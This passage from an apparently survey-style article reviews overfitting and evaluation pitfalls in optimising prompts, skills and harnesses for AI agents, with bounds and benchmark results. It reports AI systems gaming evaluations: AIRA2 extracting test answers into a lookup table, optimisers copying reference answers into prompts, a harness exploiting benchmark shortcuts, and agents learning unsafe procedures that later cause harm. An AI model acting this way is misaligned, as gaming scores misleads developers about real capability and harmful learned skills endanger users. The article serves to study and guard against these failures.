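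If short descriptions explain why the results generalise, agents should be unable to reproduce overfitted results from them. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and labels and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. For several datasets, they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 examples, or added errors to the labels. The agents trained on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Fresh agents working from 128-token summaries failed to match any of these 38 scores. They also fell short at six of the other 64 checkpoints, so failing to reproduce a score does not prove that it was overfitted.

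This shows that the check catches blatant misuse. It is weaker evidence that the check would catch the slow adaptive overfitting that can happen when an optimiser sees only scores, because agents that train on the answers overfit much more directly.

The ordinary runs also had at least 5,000 validation examples each, and the agents were writing training code rather than skills. SkillOpt's final skills are far longer than 32 tokens, which is too long for a bound based on length to be useful. But a long skill can still depend on the validation tasks through only a few decisions, in which case the bound for one-bit feedback would apply.

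### A search that stopped improving

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) examined a case in which longer searches did seem to overfit. AIRA2 is a research agent from Meta that enters old Kaggle competitions. Several copies work in parallel, each modifying an earlier solution and submitting the result to a shared pool. Earlier work on a similar agent had found that performance fell as the search went on, and that choosing the final entry by its test score, which no real competitor could do, would have raised the share of runs that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The usual explanation was that the agents had overfitted their validation data.

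In those systems, each agent made its own validation split and reported its own score. A solution could therefore look good because its split was easy or because its scoring code had a bug. In one case, a bug produced perfect validation scores regardless of the data, which ruined the rest of the search.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced this with a fixed, hidden evaluation. They divided the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final entry. A separate program did all the scoring, and the agents saw only the resulting number. Performance is the average percentile that the agent would have reached on the human leaderboards of 30 competitions:

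| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed hidden evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Performance peaked early and then slipped slightly with self-reported scores, but kept rising with the fixed evaluation. The fixed evaluation's advantage grew from 15.0 points at 24 hours to 19.7 at 72 hours. The corresponding figures in the paper's text are 13.0 and 18.4 points, but both sets are large compared with the standard errors of about four points.

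When the final entry was chosen by its score on the 10% of data used during the search, test performance continued to improve over time. If the search had overfitted that data, the results should have worsened. Choosing by score on the untouched 10% made only a marginal difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy, inconsistent evaluation, not from memorising the data. They add that true overfitting could still become a problem with more computing power.

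This is good evidence that reusing the scoring data did little harm here. The cause of the earlier decline is less certain, because the new procedure fixed the split, hid the labels and took scoring away from the agents at the same time. Any of these changes could have produced most of the improvement.

Hiding the labels also works only if the agent can't get them elsewhere. On a benchmark of questions about financial reports, AIRA2 downloaded the original dataset, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table, which earned a perfect score. The guarantees for the Ladder, REUSE and one-bit feedback all require that the optimiser can learn about the validation tasks only through the program's answers. If a public benchmark was in the optimiser model's training data, this condition fails before the first round.

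### The difficulty with small validation sets

A run can contain several false promotions and still produce a good result, as the greedy runs on Covertype did, because a false promotion may change nothing or lower the score by only a tenth of a point. Hu and Tang found much the same when accepting prompt edits greedily.

But most of the reassuring evidence about long searches comes from large validation sets. Covertype had at least 2,000 examples, and a tenth of a Kaggle training set is usually far more than 30. Skill optimisers often have 140 tasks or fewer.

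The description-length bound shows why size matters so much. Suppose a loop tests one candidate per round for 20 rounds, accepts at most four, and reveals only its decisions. There are then 6,196 possible histories. At 95% confidence, the gap between the final skill's validation score and its true success rate is at most the following number of percentage points, compared with the limit for a single skill that someone wrote without using the validation set:

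| Validation tasks | One skill written in advance | Final skill after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 45 |
| 140 | 11 | 21 |
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 3.5 |

Reuse nearly doubles the limit in every row. With 5,000 tasks, the extra uncertainty is less than two points, which would rarely change a decision. With 30 tasks, the limit was already wide without reuse, and after 20 rounds an agent that scores 80% on validation could have a true success rate of 35%. These are worst cases, and typical errors should be much smaller. But Sun and colleagues leave agent tasks such as coding for future work, and their results come from thousands of examples, so they don't show how much harm false promotions do when a gate has only 30 tasks.

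REUSE would block nearly every edit on a validation set that small. A developer can still, like REUSE, validate only promising candidates, by testing drafts on training tasks first, as GEPA does. The developer can also withhold the scores and tell the optimiser model only whether each edit passed, which did not reduce the performance of Bertran and colleagues' agents.

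## How edited text comes to fit the evaluation

Reading the text of an edit sometimes shows why it passed, which the validation score can't show. A person reading a skill may notice a rule that only one training task could have prompted.

Suppose a spreadsheet agent's skill says to add up the requested column. One training workbook has a subtotal in row 48, so the agent counts those sales twice. Either of two new rules would fix this failure:

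| Version | Rule | On a new workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Add up the requested column. | Wrong if the column contains a subtotal |
| After, general | Before adding up a column, find any rows that already hold subtotals and leave them out. | Right wherever the subtotals are |
| After, overfitted | When adding up revenue, leave out row 48. | May drop a real sale and still count a subtotal elsewhere |

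An overfitted rule rarely helps on validation tasks, so a strict gate would usually reject it if it were proposed alone. But SkillOpt can apply up to four edits at once, so the gate can accept an overfitted rule along with a useful one.

### Signs of overfitting in a skill

In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) compare two edits from one SkillOpt run on tasks that involve writing R programs for biomedical data. An edit in round 2 added general checks on output files, such as counting their rows and columns. It raised the training score by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. In round 9, the optimiser model took an instruction to create a summary file when the task requires one and applied it to every task. The training score rose by 5 points, but the test score fell by 5. If the test score changes cover all 40 test tasks, they amount to four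 tasks gained and two lost, so either could be chance. However, an unwanted file could plausibly make an agent fail.

A model that judges a skill by reading it predicts test scores better for finished skills than for single edits. Piao and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol rate finished skills on qualities such as whether they hard-code details of particular tasks. The skill with the higher rating also had the higher test score in 108 of 126 pairs. Of the 126 pairs, 36 include the skill produced by the team's own system, which had the best test score on every benchmark. If the judge always rated that skill higher, its ratings agreed with the test scores in 80% of the other 90 pairs. For 45 single edits, the judge's predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with the change in test score on spreadsheets and about zero on the R tasks. It predicted that both of the edits described above would do harm. A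 developer can use such a judge to check a final skill, but it can't replace running the agent.

Copied answers are a more blatant sign that text has been fitted to the evaluation. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026), one model learns guidelines for another model that writes prompts. Without a limit on leakage, the search drifted towards guidelines that led the second model to put the reference answer in the prompt. The method therefore limits the overlap between prompt and answer. This check misses prompts that give away only the final conclusion, so the method also looks for phrases that typically introduce an answer.

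Other systems instruct the optimiser model not to copy. Dumitrescu and colleagues forbid real order numbers and product names in ReAPO's prompts and require worked examples to use invented data. *SkillRevise* (2026) requires a skill to describe how to find a file path or value, without recording the one from training. Such instructions seem to work fairly well. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that 16 of 19 optimised prompts contained no eight-word sequence from the benchmark examples, though this test would miss a paraphrase.

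Prompt length is a less reliable sign. *Stochastic Prompt Optimization via Agent-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a prompt optimiser called SAGE, which is different from the validation gate of the same name. On FiNER, a financial-text benchmark, SAGE's prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens as it added rules to distinguish similar cases, and the gains transferred poorly to test data. Prompts from two simpler methods levelled off near 3,000 tokens. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, SAGE produced the shortest prompts, at about 1,500 tokens, because it had diagnosed a specific fault to fix.

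Repeated training doesn't always cause overfitting. Ten passes did not, and Melcer and colleagues suggest this is because recent models write a fairly complete prompt at the first step, which leaves less to add later.

### TextReg: discouraging long, narrow prompts

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, describe overfitting as wasted space in the prompt. Each rule has a scope between 0 and 1, which is its average relevance to the inputs that the prompt should handle. In a counting task, a rule to list every item before giving the total has a high scope. A rule that tomatoes count as vegetables has a low one. The waste in a prompt p is

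I(p) = number of tokens × (1 − average scope of the rules)

If a 100-token prompt has two rules with scopes of 1 and 0.8, the average scope is 0.9 and I(p) is 10. If the optimiser model then adds 60 tokens containing three rules with a scope of 0.05 each, the average falls to 0.39 and I(p) rises to about 98.

An optimiser that minimised I(p) directly could lower it by padding the prompt with trivial rules. Five rules that apply to everything, such as "read the question", might add 25 tokens, but they would raise the average scope to about 0.7 and cut I(p) to 56.

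TextReg avoids that because it never calculates I(p). Its stated goal is to minimise the training error plus a multiple of I(p), but in practice a language model makes the judgements in three steps:

1. Before an edit, the model sorts the feedback into general rules, fixes for single cases and changes of style. It keeps only the general rules. To help it decide, a "RuleBank" counts how often similar advice has come up before.
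2. After the edit, a program checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and the model judges whether its rules have become narrower. Either result produces advice to shorten or generalise the prompt.
3. The next rewrite follows this advice as far as it can while still making the corrections that the task needs.

Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on three-object logic puzzles and on problems about tracking three objects as they swap places, then tested the prompts on versions with five and seven objects. During optimisation, Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions and GPT-4o wrote the edits. The tests used four other small models, and the table gives their average accuracy in percent. REVOLVE is a variant of TextGrad that also tracks how the answers change from step to step.

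| Method | Logic, 5 objects | Logic, 7 objects | Tracking, 5 objects | Tracking, 7 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed "think step by step" prompt | 55.2 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 52.0 |
| TextGrad | 49.8 | 46.1 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| REVOLVE | 51.8 | 46.4 | 62.3 | 58.8 |
| TextGrad with a length penalty | 54.8 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| DLPO | 54.8 | 47.4 | 67.9 | 61.3 |
| TextGrad, matched budget | 54.9 | 50.1 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
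| TextReg | 56.9 | 51.5 | 68.4 | 64.1 |

TextReg did best on all four sets, but much of its lead over TextGrad comes from using more computation. It made 174 calls to the optimiser model per run, compared with TextGrad's 84. When TextGrad made 180 calls, choosing among eight rewrites at each step, TextReg's average lead fell from 7.0 points to 2.3. Each test set has 250 problems, so leads of one or two points are uncertain even after averaging four optimisation runs.

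On the logic puzzles, TextGrad's prompts scored lower than the fixed prompt and TextReg's scored only about two points higher than it, so TextReg's main benefit there was avoiding the drop in score. On two sets of arithmetic problems, TextReg's prompts scored within half a point of the fixed prompt.

Over 12 steps, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens. Its accuracy on the seven-object problems, measured with two of the models, fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts reached 160 tokens and scored 47.0%. REVOLVE's were shorter, at 131 tokens, but scored 43.9%, so keeping prompts short does not by itself ensure the highest accuracy.

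TextGrad's extra rules did help on the original task, where its prompt scored 89.8% on new three-object tracking problems, compared with 86.0% for TextReg's. A validation set of three-object problems would therefore have favoured the prompt that did worse on longer problems. A developer who expects harder tasks later needs to include some in the validation set.

### A separate agent that looks for copied answers

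*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) has a particular need to check for leaks. Before optimisation, the agent attempts each training task with the correct answer in its context. A second agent discards attempts that merely repeat the answer, and the rest become examples of how to solve the task. The optimiser model then compares each failed attempt with a successful one to find where they first diverge. This makes the diagnosis more precise but also gives the optimiser model plenty of material to copy.

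A separate gate agent therefore inspects every edited file before the harness runs again. It scores each file for leakage from 0 to 1, based on how directly the edit includes failed questions and their answers. It rejects the update if the score exceeds 0.8 or if the update adds more than five worked examples to a file. The optimiser model receives the reason for a rejection and may revise the edit up to three times before the system abandons it.

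Edits that pass this inspection are then tested on the current batch of 40 training tasks and the two batches before it. An edit that listed the answers to those tasks would score very well, so the earlier inspection is essential. A separate validation set is used only at the end of each pass, to choose among the accepted versions.

Jiang and colleagues tested removing the inspection on their in-house questions about telecom networks, with Qwen3.6-27B as the agent's model. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to 80.1%, still far above the original harness's 43.4%. This is reasonable evidence that the inspection helps, but it covers only one dataset and one model. The experiment also removed both checks at once, so the drop could be due to leaked answers, too many examples or both. Removing the comparison with successful attempts had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy to 57.8%.

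The limits are also fairly loose. An edit that reveals part of an answer could score below 0.8. The limit on examples applies to each update, so ten accepted updates could add 50 examples to one file.

### How much data a likely prompt needs

The description-length bound treats all texts of a given length alike. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead starts from a prior, which gives every possible prompt a probability. The more likely the chosen prompt is under the prior, the fewer tasks are needed to trust its score. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) used a language model as the prior, so a prompt's probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each successive token.

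Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, extend this to small datasets by putting a description of the task in the language model's context first. A question about hate speech is unlikely as a random piece of text, but much more likely after a sentence saying that the task is to detect hate speech. For a single prompt p, the standard bound in their paper is

true error ≤ training error + √( [ ln(1/P(p)) + ln(m/δ) ] / 2m )

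Here m is the number of examples used to choose the prompt, P(p) is the prior probability of prompt p, and δ is again the chance that the bound fails. The general version covers a method that ends with a distribution Q over several prompts, and replaces ln(1/P(p)) with KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q is from the prior P.

Madras and colleagues' best case is the prompt "Is this hate speech?", for which ln(1/P(p)) is 17.4. With 160 examples and δ = 0.1, ln(m/δ) is 7.4, so the last term of the bound is √(24.8/320), or 27.8 percentage points. Adding the training error of 13.1% gives an upper bound of 40.9% on the true error. For a long prompt that asks about prejudice towards specific groups and lists several characteristics, ln(1/P(p)) is 83.3 and the last term is 53 points. Reducing that term to 27.8 points would take nearly 600 examples.

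The experiments use a different formula, which is tighter when the training error is close to zero:

true error ≤ e + √( 2eA/m ) + 2A/m,  with A = ln(1/P(p)) + ln( 2√m / δ )

Here e is the training error. For the short prompt and 160 examples, this formula gives 61%. Madras and colleagues report 46.8% for 160 examples, but their formula gives that figure only with about 254. Either bound is very loose, since the prompt's test error was 11.2% and random guessing on yes-or-no questions gives 50%. The other bounds in the main results range from 69.5% to 198%, and any bound above 100% is uninformative.

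In that experiment, ProTeGi searched for the prompt with the lowest bound, a criterion that favours short, natural wording. The two prompts it found with an informative prior had test errors of 11.2% and 10.4%, compared with 14.1% for the one found by maximising accuracy alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the penalty helps.

Skills are too long for these bounds to be useful. SkillOpt's shortest final skill has 379 tokens. If a language model assigned each token a probability of about 37%, ln(1/P(p)) would be 379, and keeping the bound's last term to ten points with δ = 0.05 would require about 19,600 tasks. The prior also has to be fixed without using the m examples, because a model exposed to the training answers would assign a high probability to a leaked answer.

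### Fitting the wrong score

An agent can overfit the sample of tasks, in which case it scores lower on new ones. It can also overfit a faulty scorer, in which case its score stays high on new tasks while it does something its developer does not want. More validation tasks help with the first problem but not the second, because the same faulty scorer is used on every new task. The bounds above don't address the second problem either, because their "true error" is error according to the scorer.

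The false rule against answering "unknown" in Melcer's puzzle prompt is a mild case of fitting the evaluation, because it also raises scores on the test set. Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking". *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) warns that a skill can similarly end up favouring an answer option that recurs in training, or a layout that suits one model.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an edit that raised an agent's score by adopting phrasing the judging model favoured, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. *Veritas* (2026) reports that programs that check benchmark answers also contain flaws, even after costly expert review. An optimisation loop uses their verdicts without verifying them.

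The consequences are worse when succeeding at a task means doing harm. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save skills from completed tasks. Some of those tasks had harmful objectives, so a successful attempt could teach the agent an unsafe procedure. They examined whether the agent would later repeat that procedure when nobody had asked for anything harmful.

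The benchmark has 525 tasks in 25 sequences. Each sequence alternates nine harmful tasks with nine related ordinary ones, in blocks of three, and ends with three ordinary tasks in a new session. Only the saved skills carry over from one task to the next. Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-learning method, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7.

Every combination wrote unsafe skills. In the new session, 19 combinations retrieved one. The main judging model found that 15 did harm, and a second judging model found 14. On average, the agents did harm in 13.1% of new-session tasks. When ordinary tasks replaced the harmful ones during learning, the rate was 1.5%, which is strong evidence that the harm came from what the agents had learned. The main judge found no harm in the new session from the unsafe skills SkillOpt wrote with the four agents.

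A developer who looked only at ordinary tasks could easily miss the problem. Compared with agents that saved no skills, 15 combinations completed more of the ordinary tasks during learning, and 17 completed more of the harmful ones. Both changes would count as improvements under a gate based on the number of completed tasks.

Mao and colleagues also tested a safeguard called SafeEvolve. One model marks unsafe passages in each new skill, and another may delete or narrow them but not add text. The system later retires skills that lead to harm. The table gives results for one agent, OpenClaw, averaged over two learning methods, as percentages of the new-session tasks. SecureClaw is an existing rule-based security tool.

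| Safeguard | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| SafeEvolve's controls, judging usefulness only | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| SecureClaw | 4.7 | 60.0 |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP, which also protects useful steps | 5.3 | 52.0 |

All four safeguards greatly reduced harm, but the results don't show that SafeEvolve is the best. Each row covers 150 attempts, so SafeEvolve and SecureClaw differ by only one harmful attempt. SecureClaw also completed 29 more tasks. The version that checked only for usefulness prevented most of the harm and completed the most tasks, perhaps because it also discarded many poor skills. It still did harm in 12 attempts, twice as many as SafeEvolve.

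## Do the gains hold on unseen tasks?

An optimised skill is useful mainly if it works on new tasks of the same kind, with the same model and harness. Published gains on such tasks range from zero to more than 50 percentage points.

### SkillOpt's test results

Yang and colleagues tested SkillOpt with seven models on six benchmarks. They also ran GPT-5.5 on five of the benchmarks inside two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, for a total of 52 combinations. In every combination, SkillOpt's skill had the highest test score or tied for it. The alternatives included skills written by people, a skill that GPT-5.5 wrote in a single attempt, and the output of optimisers such as GEPA and TextGrad.

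In direct chat, without either coding agent, GPT-5.5 scored 23.5 points higher on average with SkillOpt's skills than with none. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved:

| Benchmark | No skill | Hand-written skill | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 77.7 | 81.8 | 87.3 |
| Spreadsheets | 41.8 | 72.9 | 80.7 |
| OfficeQA | 33.1 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| DocVQA | 78.8 | 90.1 | 91.2 |
| LiveMath | 37.6 | 38.4 | 66.9 |
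| ALFWorld | 83.6 | 91.8 | 95.5 |
| Average | 58.8 | 73.7 | 82.3 |

The gains on spreadsheets and OfficeQA are far too large to be noise, and SkillOpt reached similar scores on both when Shen and colleagues reran it. But much of the improvement is possible without an optimiser. The hand-written skills alone gained 31 of the 39 points on spreadsheets and 34 of the 39 on OfficeQA. SkillOpt's average lead over the hand-written skills is 8.6 points, and more than half of that comes from LiveMath.

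SkillOpt's perfect record probably overstates its advantage a little. In the 42 direct-chat comparisons, it led the best alternative by one point or less 11 times, tied once and never trailed. Chance should have produced a few narrow losses too, so Yang and colleagues may have reported some of SkillOpt's better runs, as they seem to have done for three of the GPT-5.5 scores.

### Shortcuts that also work on the test tasks

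LiveMath has a flaw that makes its large gain hard to interpret. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined the answer options in SkillOpt's split of the benchmark. In 21 of the 35 training questions, one option is that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven. This option is the right answer all 21 times. It is also the right answer in all 53 of the 124 test questions where it appears, so an agent that picks it whenever it appears gets 43% of the test right without doing any mathematics.

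SkillOpt's published LiveMath skill has a rule to prefer "a justified stronger-result option" over weaker true statements. The rule still requires a justification, so some of GPT-5.5's 29-point gain may come from better reasoning. When Ding and colleagues ran SkillOpt on LiveMath with the small model Qwen3.5-4B, disabling the shortcut removed 88% of the gain on the training questions.

The same problem appeared with other optimisers. Ding and colleagues ran Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and Agentic Harness Engineering (Lin's system, which predicts what each edit will fix) in 25 combinations of optimiser, benchmark and model, using 11 Qwen and Claude models. They divided each gain on the training tasks into three parts:

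- **Overfitting** is the drop in score when they disable the shortcuts they found in the new harness.
- **Extra computation** is the gain from giving the starting harness as much computation as the new one, for example by taking a vote over several answers.
- **The remainder** is the most that could come from a better harness, since some shortcuts may have escaped detection.

In the 21 combinations with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. These shares depended heavily on the benchmark. Overfitting was the main source of the gain on LiveMath and ALFWorld but was rare on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems.

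On ALFWorld, Meta-Harness turned the harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B into a 503-line program that never called the model. The program listed the likely locations of 47 kinds of object and followed fixed steps for cleaning, heating and cooling them. It solved every training task. The ALFWorld harnesses were also nearly perfect on test tasks, including kinds of task that Ding and colleagues had kept out of the search. The optimiser, Claude Opus 4.8, probably already had information about the benchmark. A separate test set can't reveal this kind of shortcut, because the shortcut works there too.

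On the other benchmarks, the test gain was smaller than the training gain in 13 of 15 combinations, and in four the new harness did worse than the old one. The winner's curse alone would make the test gain somewhat smaller. Ding and colleagues also tried choosing Meta-Harness's final version by validation score, which raised the test score in 10 of 16 combinations and lowered it in six.

### A research agent on new topics

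In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) took more care to keep the test tasks separate. Their agent searched a fixed collection of news articles and wrote a report with citations. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and GEPA edited its two prompts using GPT-5.5 as the optimiser model. The reward was zero if the answer was wrong. Otherwise it was a weighted average of scores for the citations, such as whether each source existed and supported the claim.

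GEPA used 24 tasks for training and 24 for validation. The 500 test tasks covered 254 topics, none of which appeared in the other two sets. The average test reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107. The new prompts did better on 287 tasks, worse on 147 and the same on 66. Most of the gain came from better citations. On a subset of 200 tasks, the share of correct answers rose only from 89.5% to 92.5%. The largest losses were on tasks where the agent had previously hedged but now committed to a wrong answer, because the new prompts put the answer first.

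Two further optimisation runs gained 0.130 and 0.112 on the same test tasks. The average gain over the three runs was 0.107, which is much stronger evidence than a single run would give. The validation gains were 0.202, 0.290 and 0.147, larger than the test gain in every run and 2.6 times as large in one.

Nearly half of the first run's best prompt was a list of training questions with their answers, but memorisation doesn't seem to explain the gap. On those same 24 questions, the new prompts gained only 0.090, about as much as on unseen topics. Lumer and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to the winner's curse, because GEPA picked the best of seven candidates using a noisy judge's scores on 24 tasks.

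They also tested the prompts with the memorised answers deleted. On 100 test tasks, this version gained 0.047, or 57% of the full gain of 0.083. This suggests that the general rules account for much of the gain, although at this sample size the 0.047 could be chance. They call this version a hand-written recipe, but it is the optimiser's own text with parts removed, so the result doesn't suggest that a person would have thought of the rules.

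The written feedback seems to have helped. Test reward rose by an average of 0.075 when GEPA's optimiser model received a separate comment on each aspect of the citations, but fell by an average of 0.021 when it received a single overall score. Each average covers only two optimisation runs, and one of the single-score runs may have produced no improvement to accept. The new prompts also used about 32% more tokens per query in a check of six queries.

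*MedSkill-E²* (2026) also found gains in medicine. The number of correct test tasks rose from 74 to 82 out of 87 in the first of three complete optimisation runs, and the advantage held across the three runs. The method runs each validation task three times before choosing a skill, which makes the choice less dependent on luck.

### Terminal-Bench with equal budgets

Wang and colleagues found no gain on command-line tasks when they used Agentic Harness Engineering on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. They turned off the component that looks up harnesses others have built for the benchmark, so any improvement had to come from the agent's own attempts. The starting harness gave the model only a shell.

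The system wrote edits using 45 tasks, and Wang and colleagues chose the best harness on 10 validation tasks and tested it on 34 others. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 |

Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting. But the evolved harness gained only 2.1 points even when they searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so there was little improvement to lose. The experiment could also have missed a moderate gain. If two equally good harnesses get different results on 20% of tasks in a single run, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of about three points. The harness was chosen using 10 tasks, where a single score has a standard error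 of about 15 points, so a better harness could easily have scored lower.

Their other main experiment tested whether the attempts used for optimisation would be better used on the tasks themselves. Every method had five attempts at each of the 89 tasks and could see the results of the tasks' own tests. Five independent attempts with the starting harness solved 82.0% of tasks on average over the three models, compared with 69.7% for the evolved harness.

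The 82.0% counts a task as solved if any of five attempts passed its tests, while the 69.7% is the success rate of a single attempt. Harness evolution reaches 79.0% when any success among five attempts counts, only three points behind. A developer can pick out the successful attempt this way only when each new task comes with tests. When a model had to choose among the five attempts without tests, the average success rate was 72.3%. In that experiment, the starting harness scored 68.2% and the evolved one 67.4%.

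Repeated attempts also use five times as much compute on every future task, whereas optimisation is done once. The comparison still matters, because an optimiser that can't beat simple retries on its training tasks has probably not learned much about them.

Other papers on harness optimisation report better results on similar tasks. *ModularRSI* (2026) reports gains on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview after optimising the harness on 120 separate tasks, more than twice as many as Wang and colleagues used. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several studies in which gains shrank or vanished on new tasks. It draws each training batch from five benchmarks, so that an edit has to suit all of them, and measures the effect only on held-out tasks.

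### Adapting to one game at a time

Wang and colleagues found large gains on games. They used ARC-AGI-3, which has 25 public games with no instructions and bases an agent's score on how few actions it needs compared with a person. They also used five longer games from EdgeBench, including NetHack and a theme-park simulator. They compared two methods with the same budget, either 2,000 actions or 12 hours. One let the agent refine its play with a fixed harness, and the other also let it revise the harness.

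| Games and model | Fixed harness | Revised harness |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 77.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 38.2 |
| EdgeBench, Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| EdgeBench, GPT-5.4 | 45.9 | 49.8 |

The relative gains are about 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% on EdgeBench. On ARC-AGI-3, an agent that could revise only its memory scored 59.3 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 25.9 with GPT-5.6 Terra, so letting the agent also write its own skills and tools added a good deal. On one game, those skills and tools raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 11.8 to 100. The EdgeBench results are less consistent, and revising the harness lowered GPT-5.4's score on two of the five games.

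None of these results show whether a harness can be reused. The agent revised its harness for the game it was playing, and the EdgeBench result is the highest score it reached along the way. A harness that suits one game may be useless in another. The results do show that editing the harness can be a good use of effort on a long, unfamiliar task that gives frequent feedback.

### Sixteen learned skills and no average gain

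*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* presents BiPA, a method for measuring how a learned skill changes an agent's success and costs. The team applied it to GEPA, SkillOpt and SkillAdam on three benchmarks of long tasks: 18 test tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, 75 customer-service tasks from τ³-bench and 120 business workflows from AutomationBench. The agent ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna as its models.

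Every optimiser began with the same hand-written skill, a general procedure of 580 words that requires a fresh check before the agent says a task is complete. The validation sets had 30 tasks, or nine on Terminal-Bench. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark and model | No skill | Starting skill | GEPA | SkillOpt | SkillAdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
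| Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek | 72.2 | 75.9 | 74.1 | 64.8 | 68.5 |
| τ³-bench, DeepSeek | 73.8 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 79.1 | 75.1 |
| AutomationBench, DeepSeek | 36.4 | 45.0 | 44.2 | 41.7 | 44.7 |
| Terminal-Bench, Luna | 70.6 | 68.6 | unchanged | unchanged | 74.5 |
| τ³-bench, Luna | 64.9 | 69.3 | 65.3 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| AutomationBench, Luna | 27.5 | 37.2 | 41.4 | 42.8 | 43.6 |

Of the 18 optimisation runs, 16 produced a new skill and two returned the starting skill. Across all their test tasks, the 16 learned skills scored 0.1 points higher than the starting skill, with a 95% upper limit of 1.6 points. The nine skills for DeepSeek averaged 1.4 points lower than the starting skill, and the seven for Luna averaged 1.6 points higher.

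The validation scores had looked much better. With DeepSeek, SkillOpt and GEPA reported validation gains of 3 to 17 points. SkillAdam reported 20 to 40, but it adds up gains from small batches, so a lucky result stays in the total. To find out how much of this luck could explain, the team replayed each run with candidates that were identical to the starting skill:

1. Estimate the starting skill's chance of solving each validation task from its recorded attempts.
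2. Use these chances to draw a random pass or fail on every task for each simulated candidate.
3. Apply the optimiser's own acceptance rule to the simulated scores, and record the gain it reports.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times, and count how often the simulated gain is at least as large as the real one.

The unchanged candidates matched or beat the reported gain in 56% to 94% of replays for SkillOpt and GEPA with DeepSeek, and in 25% to 88% for SkillAdam. The reported gains are therefore not evidence that any edit helped.

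A starting score that was low by chance explains much of this. In every SkillOpt and GEPA run with DeepSeek, the optimiser measured its gain from the lowest of the starting skill's two or three validation scores. The other scores were one to five tasks higher, a difference about as large as the gains. If the replay draws the starting score at random, the gains reported on τ³-bench become unlikely, with probabilities of 2% to 17%. A developer can avoid most of this error by running the starting skill several times before optimising it.

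Another precaution is to require a candidate to win twice. In simulations, a gate that required one win on the validation set accepted 24% to 41% of unchanged candidates. Requiring a second win reduced this to 6% to 17%, and the gate still accepted 55% to 94% of edits that truly solved two more validation tasks.

AutomationBench with Luna is the most likely exception to the overall result. All three learned skills beat the starting skill there, by 4.2 to 6.4 points. Only SkillAdam's gain exceeded the 5.8-point gap between the starting skill's best and worst runs, but gains from all three skills are stronger evidence than a gain from one.

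The team also shortened SkillOpt's training from four passes to one, except on Terminal-Bench with Luna. In the other five experiments, SkillOpt therefore never ran its comparison between passes, which had the largest effect in its ablations. A full run might have done better, but the shorter training wouldn't explain the results for GEPA or SkillAdam.

### Why the learned skills cost more

The 16 skills caused the agent to read about 16% more input tokens per task. This result is much clearer than the one for task success. For eight of the nine DeepSeek skills, every test run used more input tokens than any run of the starting skill. The increase also appeared on tasks that both skills solved every time, so it doesn't come from solving harder tasks.

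The longer text of the skill is only a small part of the cost. OpenCode sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. If a task takes R turns, the fixed text at the start has F tokens and each turn adds h tokens to the conversation, the total input is

R × F + h × R(R − 1)/2

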